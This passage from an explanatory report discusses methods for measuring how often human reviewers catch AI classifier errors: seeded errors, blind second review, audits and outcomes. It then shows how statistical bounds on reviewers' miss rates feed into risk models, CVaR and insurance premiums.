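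The crowd workers described in an earlier section, who checked the Sonnet model, also had almost the same error rate with and without its help. But if we count their unaided disagreements with the model as overrides, their sensitivity fell from 0.38 without help to 0.16 with it, and their bias rose from 0.53 to 0.90. With help, they were worse at telling the model's errors from its correct answers and more reluctant to disagree with it.

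### Planting known errors

A *seeded error* is a known error that an organisation places in a reviewer's workload to see whether she catches it. Airports have long done this with *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was a projection. If it was, she checks the bag again with the projected image removed.

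Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, took about 100 projections per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 0.8 took 214 projections on average. Fewer projections per person are enough for a risk model because it uses the team's average catch rate, not a ranking of its members.

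The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. Screeners who found more projected threats were more likely to find the real items, so the projections measure a relevant skill. But screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected threats. A company that seeds errors could run a few covert tests and lower its estimated catch rate accordingly.

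Projected threats may be easier to find because some look artificial. Buser and colleagues report that when screeners rated a sample for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), about a third looked unrealistic. Screeners may also learn to recognise the stored images. Their scores rose over the four years, but it wasn't possible to tell from the data how much of this was skill and how much familiarity.

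The airport's data also omitted how often screeners wrongly rejected harmless bags, so a screener who rejected every bag would have scored 100%. To calculate sensitivity and bias, a company must also seed correct outputs and count how many of them reviewers override.

Seeding also makes errors more common. Airports seed partly for this reason, to counter the prevalence effect, but the measured catch rate may then hold only while the seeding continues. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than when they later read the same cases in a session with many cancers.

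If errors are seeded slowly, it takes a long time to collect enough of them. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 cases a year, ten of which contain a classifier error. Adding 300 seeded errors in a year would make errors 30 times as common. Adding ten a year would only double the number of errors, but one reviewer would need 30 years to see 300 seeded errors, and a team of 30 reviewers would need one year.

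The main weakness of seeding for tail risk is that it covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Allegheny County could have seeded thousands of wrong risk scores without learning how its hotline workers would respond to a fault nobody had imagined.

### Second readers, audits and outcomes

In a *blind second review*, another person judges the case without seeing the classifier's output or the first reviewer's decision. This uses real errors and leaves their frequency unchanged. Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 errors and the second finds 50, of which 40 are the same. The first reviewer caught 40 of the second's 50, so her catch rate appears to be 80%. That implies 75 errors in total, five of which neither found. But if there were 25 more errors that neither reviewer could detect, the counts would be the same and her true catch rate would be 60%. Blind review tends to overestimate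 the catch rate when the same cases are hard for everyone. Someone also has to settle disagreements between the reviewers.

If reviewers see only flagged cases, a company can audit a random sample of the unflagged ones. Finding no errors among 1,000 would put the error rate below about 0.3%. A 0.3% error rate among the examinations that the PRAIM software tagged as normal would still mean about 460 cancers. EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The analyst must then weight the results, so that an error from a group sampled at one in ten counts as ten. Audits also come after the decision, when the harm may already have happened.

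The fourth method is to wait for the outcome, such as an interval cancer or a loan default. This doesn't rely on another reviewer's opinion, but it is subject to the selective labels problem and can take years, during which the software and staff may change.

A company could combine these methods by using seeded errors for known severe failures, audits for unflagged cases, and outcomes as a later check on both. None of them gives a good estimate for a severe error that is both rare and unfamiliar.

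### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches all 30 of 30 seeded errors. If her true miss rate were 10%, she would manage this only 4% of the time (0.9^30), so we can be 95% confident that it is below about 10%. In general, when there are no misses in n tests, the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. The table includes results with misses, using the equivalent exact calculation.

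| Seeded errors | Missed | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 24% |
| 300 | 30 | 10% | 13% |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |

Three misses in 30 give an estimated miss rate of 10%, just low enough for the tenfold credit that chemical plants give for responding to an alarm. But the result is also compatible with a miss rate of 24%, at which review would reduce errors only about fourfold.

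These bounds assume that the seeded errors are a random sample of the errors in question and that each is an independent test. Thirty near-copies of one error are closer to a single test. The bounds also don't account for the possibility that seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones, and running more tests would not fix this.

The sensitivity formula fails for a perfect score because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of tests, so 30 out of 30 becomes 98.4%. This makes the formula work, but a risk model shouldn't use the resulting 1.6% as a cautious miss rate, because the upper bound on the miss rate is six times as high.

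### A separate credit for each severity class

A company can combine these measurements into a credit by dividing errors into classes according to how much they cost. The expected loss after review is

sum over classes of (number of errors × miss rate × cost per error) + cost of wrong overrides.

For severe errors, the company uses the upper bound on the miss rate instead of the observed rate. This approach combines known methods but is not an established standard for human review.

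Take the earlier example of a classifier that makes 190 errors costing $1,000 each and 10 costing $100,000 each, a total of $1.19 million. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of the ordinary errors and make 49 wrong overrides at $1,000 each. The credit then depends mostly on what the company knows about severe errors:

| Test on severe errors | Miss rate used | Expected loss after review | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
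| None | 100% | $1.125m | 5% |
| 3 of 30 missed | 24% | $0.365m | 69% |
| 0 of 30 missed | 9.5% | $0.220m | 82% |
| 0 of 299 missed | 1% | $0.135m | 89% |

The first 30 tests are worth far more than the next 269. A company with larger severe losses would have reason to test further.

The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. If reviewers missed 3 of 30 errors, the best guess for the miss rate would be close to 10%. Using upper bounds for a dozen classes would also overstate the total, since the true miss rate is unlikely to be that high in every class. But pessimism is safer for severe errors, because too much credit could leave the company unable to cover its losses in a bad year, while too little mainly costs it some extra capital or premium.

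### Recalculating CVaR

The 69% credit in the table applies to the expected loss, not to CVaR. To calculate CVaR with review, the company should simulate many possible years, work out which errors reviewers would catch in each, add the cost of wrong overrides, and average the worst 5% of the resulting losses.

Suppose a faulty update strikes in two years out of 100 and adds 200 severe errors, which cost $20 million. The company has never tested its reviewers on such errors, so it assumes they miss them all. For simplicity, all other years have the losses calculated above, with 3 of 30 seeded severe errors missed. CVaR at the 95% level is then the average of the two fault years and three ordinary ones, in millions of dollars:

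| | Ordinary year | Fault year | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1.19 | 21.19 | 9.19 |
| Review | 0.37 | 20.37 | 8.37 |
| 69% credit applied to every loss | 0.37 | 6.50 | 2.82 |

Review lowers CVaR by only 9%, so applying the 69% credit to every loss would understate the remaining tail risk by a factor of three.

The company could earn more credit by showing that it can stop a fault early. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to changes in the system. To test systemic oversight, the company could plant a run of similar errors and see whether anyone reports the pattern and gets the classifier switched off. Each run counts as one test, however many errors it contains.

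Suppose all five drills succeed, and a successful response limits the damage from a fault to $2 million. Five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. At that rate, CVaR falls to $4.4 million, about half its value without review. In this example, five drills lower CVaR more than any number of further tests on individual errors would.

### The case for a flat credit

A simpler rule would give every reviewed process the same modest credit. A small lender may have seen only a handful of severe errors, too few to define classes, let alone plant 30 realistic examples in each. A company could also game the classes by drawing the boundaries so that the errors its reviewers miss fall into a class with low costs. And each software update could make the measurements out of date.

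Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar choice for regulators. A checklist can confirm with little effort that a reviewer has had training and has a stop button, but not that she catches errors. Testing her on actual errors can show this, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply in another setting. They suggest combining the two, for example by testing only where the checklist leaves doubt.

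A flat credit seems reasonable for routine losses, where an error of 20 or 30 percentage points is tolerable. It is hard to defend for severe losses, because a credit low enough to be safe for an untested shared fault would be close to zero. A workable compromise would be to give a flat credit for routine errors and none for severe errors until the company has tested its reviewers on them.

### What insurers could check and reward

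*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how insurers could cover AI agents. (Trout's employer underwrites AI risks, so it has an interest in this market.) The paper recommends that underwriters ask about human oversight, "ideally including override rates and correction acceptance". The first table in this section shows why an insurer can learn little from an override rate alone. Whether the organisation accepts corrections matters more, as the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County showed.

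Trout and colleagues warn that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. They propose several kinds of evidence that an insurer could check instead:

- **Activity logs** can show whether the system stops for human approval when it should. This confirms that cases reach a reviewer, though not that she catches the errors.
- **Regular performance tests**, perhaps every quarter, measure how often the system fails in expected conditions. An auditor could add seeded errors to measure the reviewers as well.
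- **Chaos testing** introduces faults on purpose to see whether the wider system contains them. With reviewers included, this would work much like the drills described above.

They also want insurers to reward better safeguards with lower premiums. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. These figures show that large discounts are commercially possible, but not how large a discount human review should earn.

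Xu and colleagues suggest a premium that includes the expected loss plus a fraction of CVaR. With a fraction of 0.3, one of the values they test, and no other charges, the company in the example would pay $4.3 million without review and $3.3 million with it, a discount of 25%. The five successful drills would raise the discount to 57%. An insurer that applied the 69% credit to the whole premium would charge only $1.3 million, less than a third of the $4.4 million CVaR that remains even after the drills.

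The insurer and the company may also need different credits. Trout and colleagues say the most workable approach today is to exclude losses caused by failures at suppliers of the underlying AI models, because one such failure could hit many policyholders at once. If the faulty update came from such a supplier, the policy would not cover the $20 million loss. The insurer could then give a generous discount for review of ordinary errors, but the company would still bear the loss and should include it in its own risk model.

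Accurate premiums don't reduce tail risk unless they change what companies do. In a simulation of software agents, Xu and colleagues cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task, but CVaR before insurance stayed the same. It fell when they added targeted controls, such as human review of the tasks where the expected saving exceeded the cost. The size of the fall depends on how effective the controls were assumed to be, and the real-world records came mostly from coding, so the simulation doesn't show how much review would help a hospital or a bank. Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether companies would improve their review to earn a discount, which is the response Trout and colleagues are counting on.
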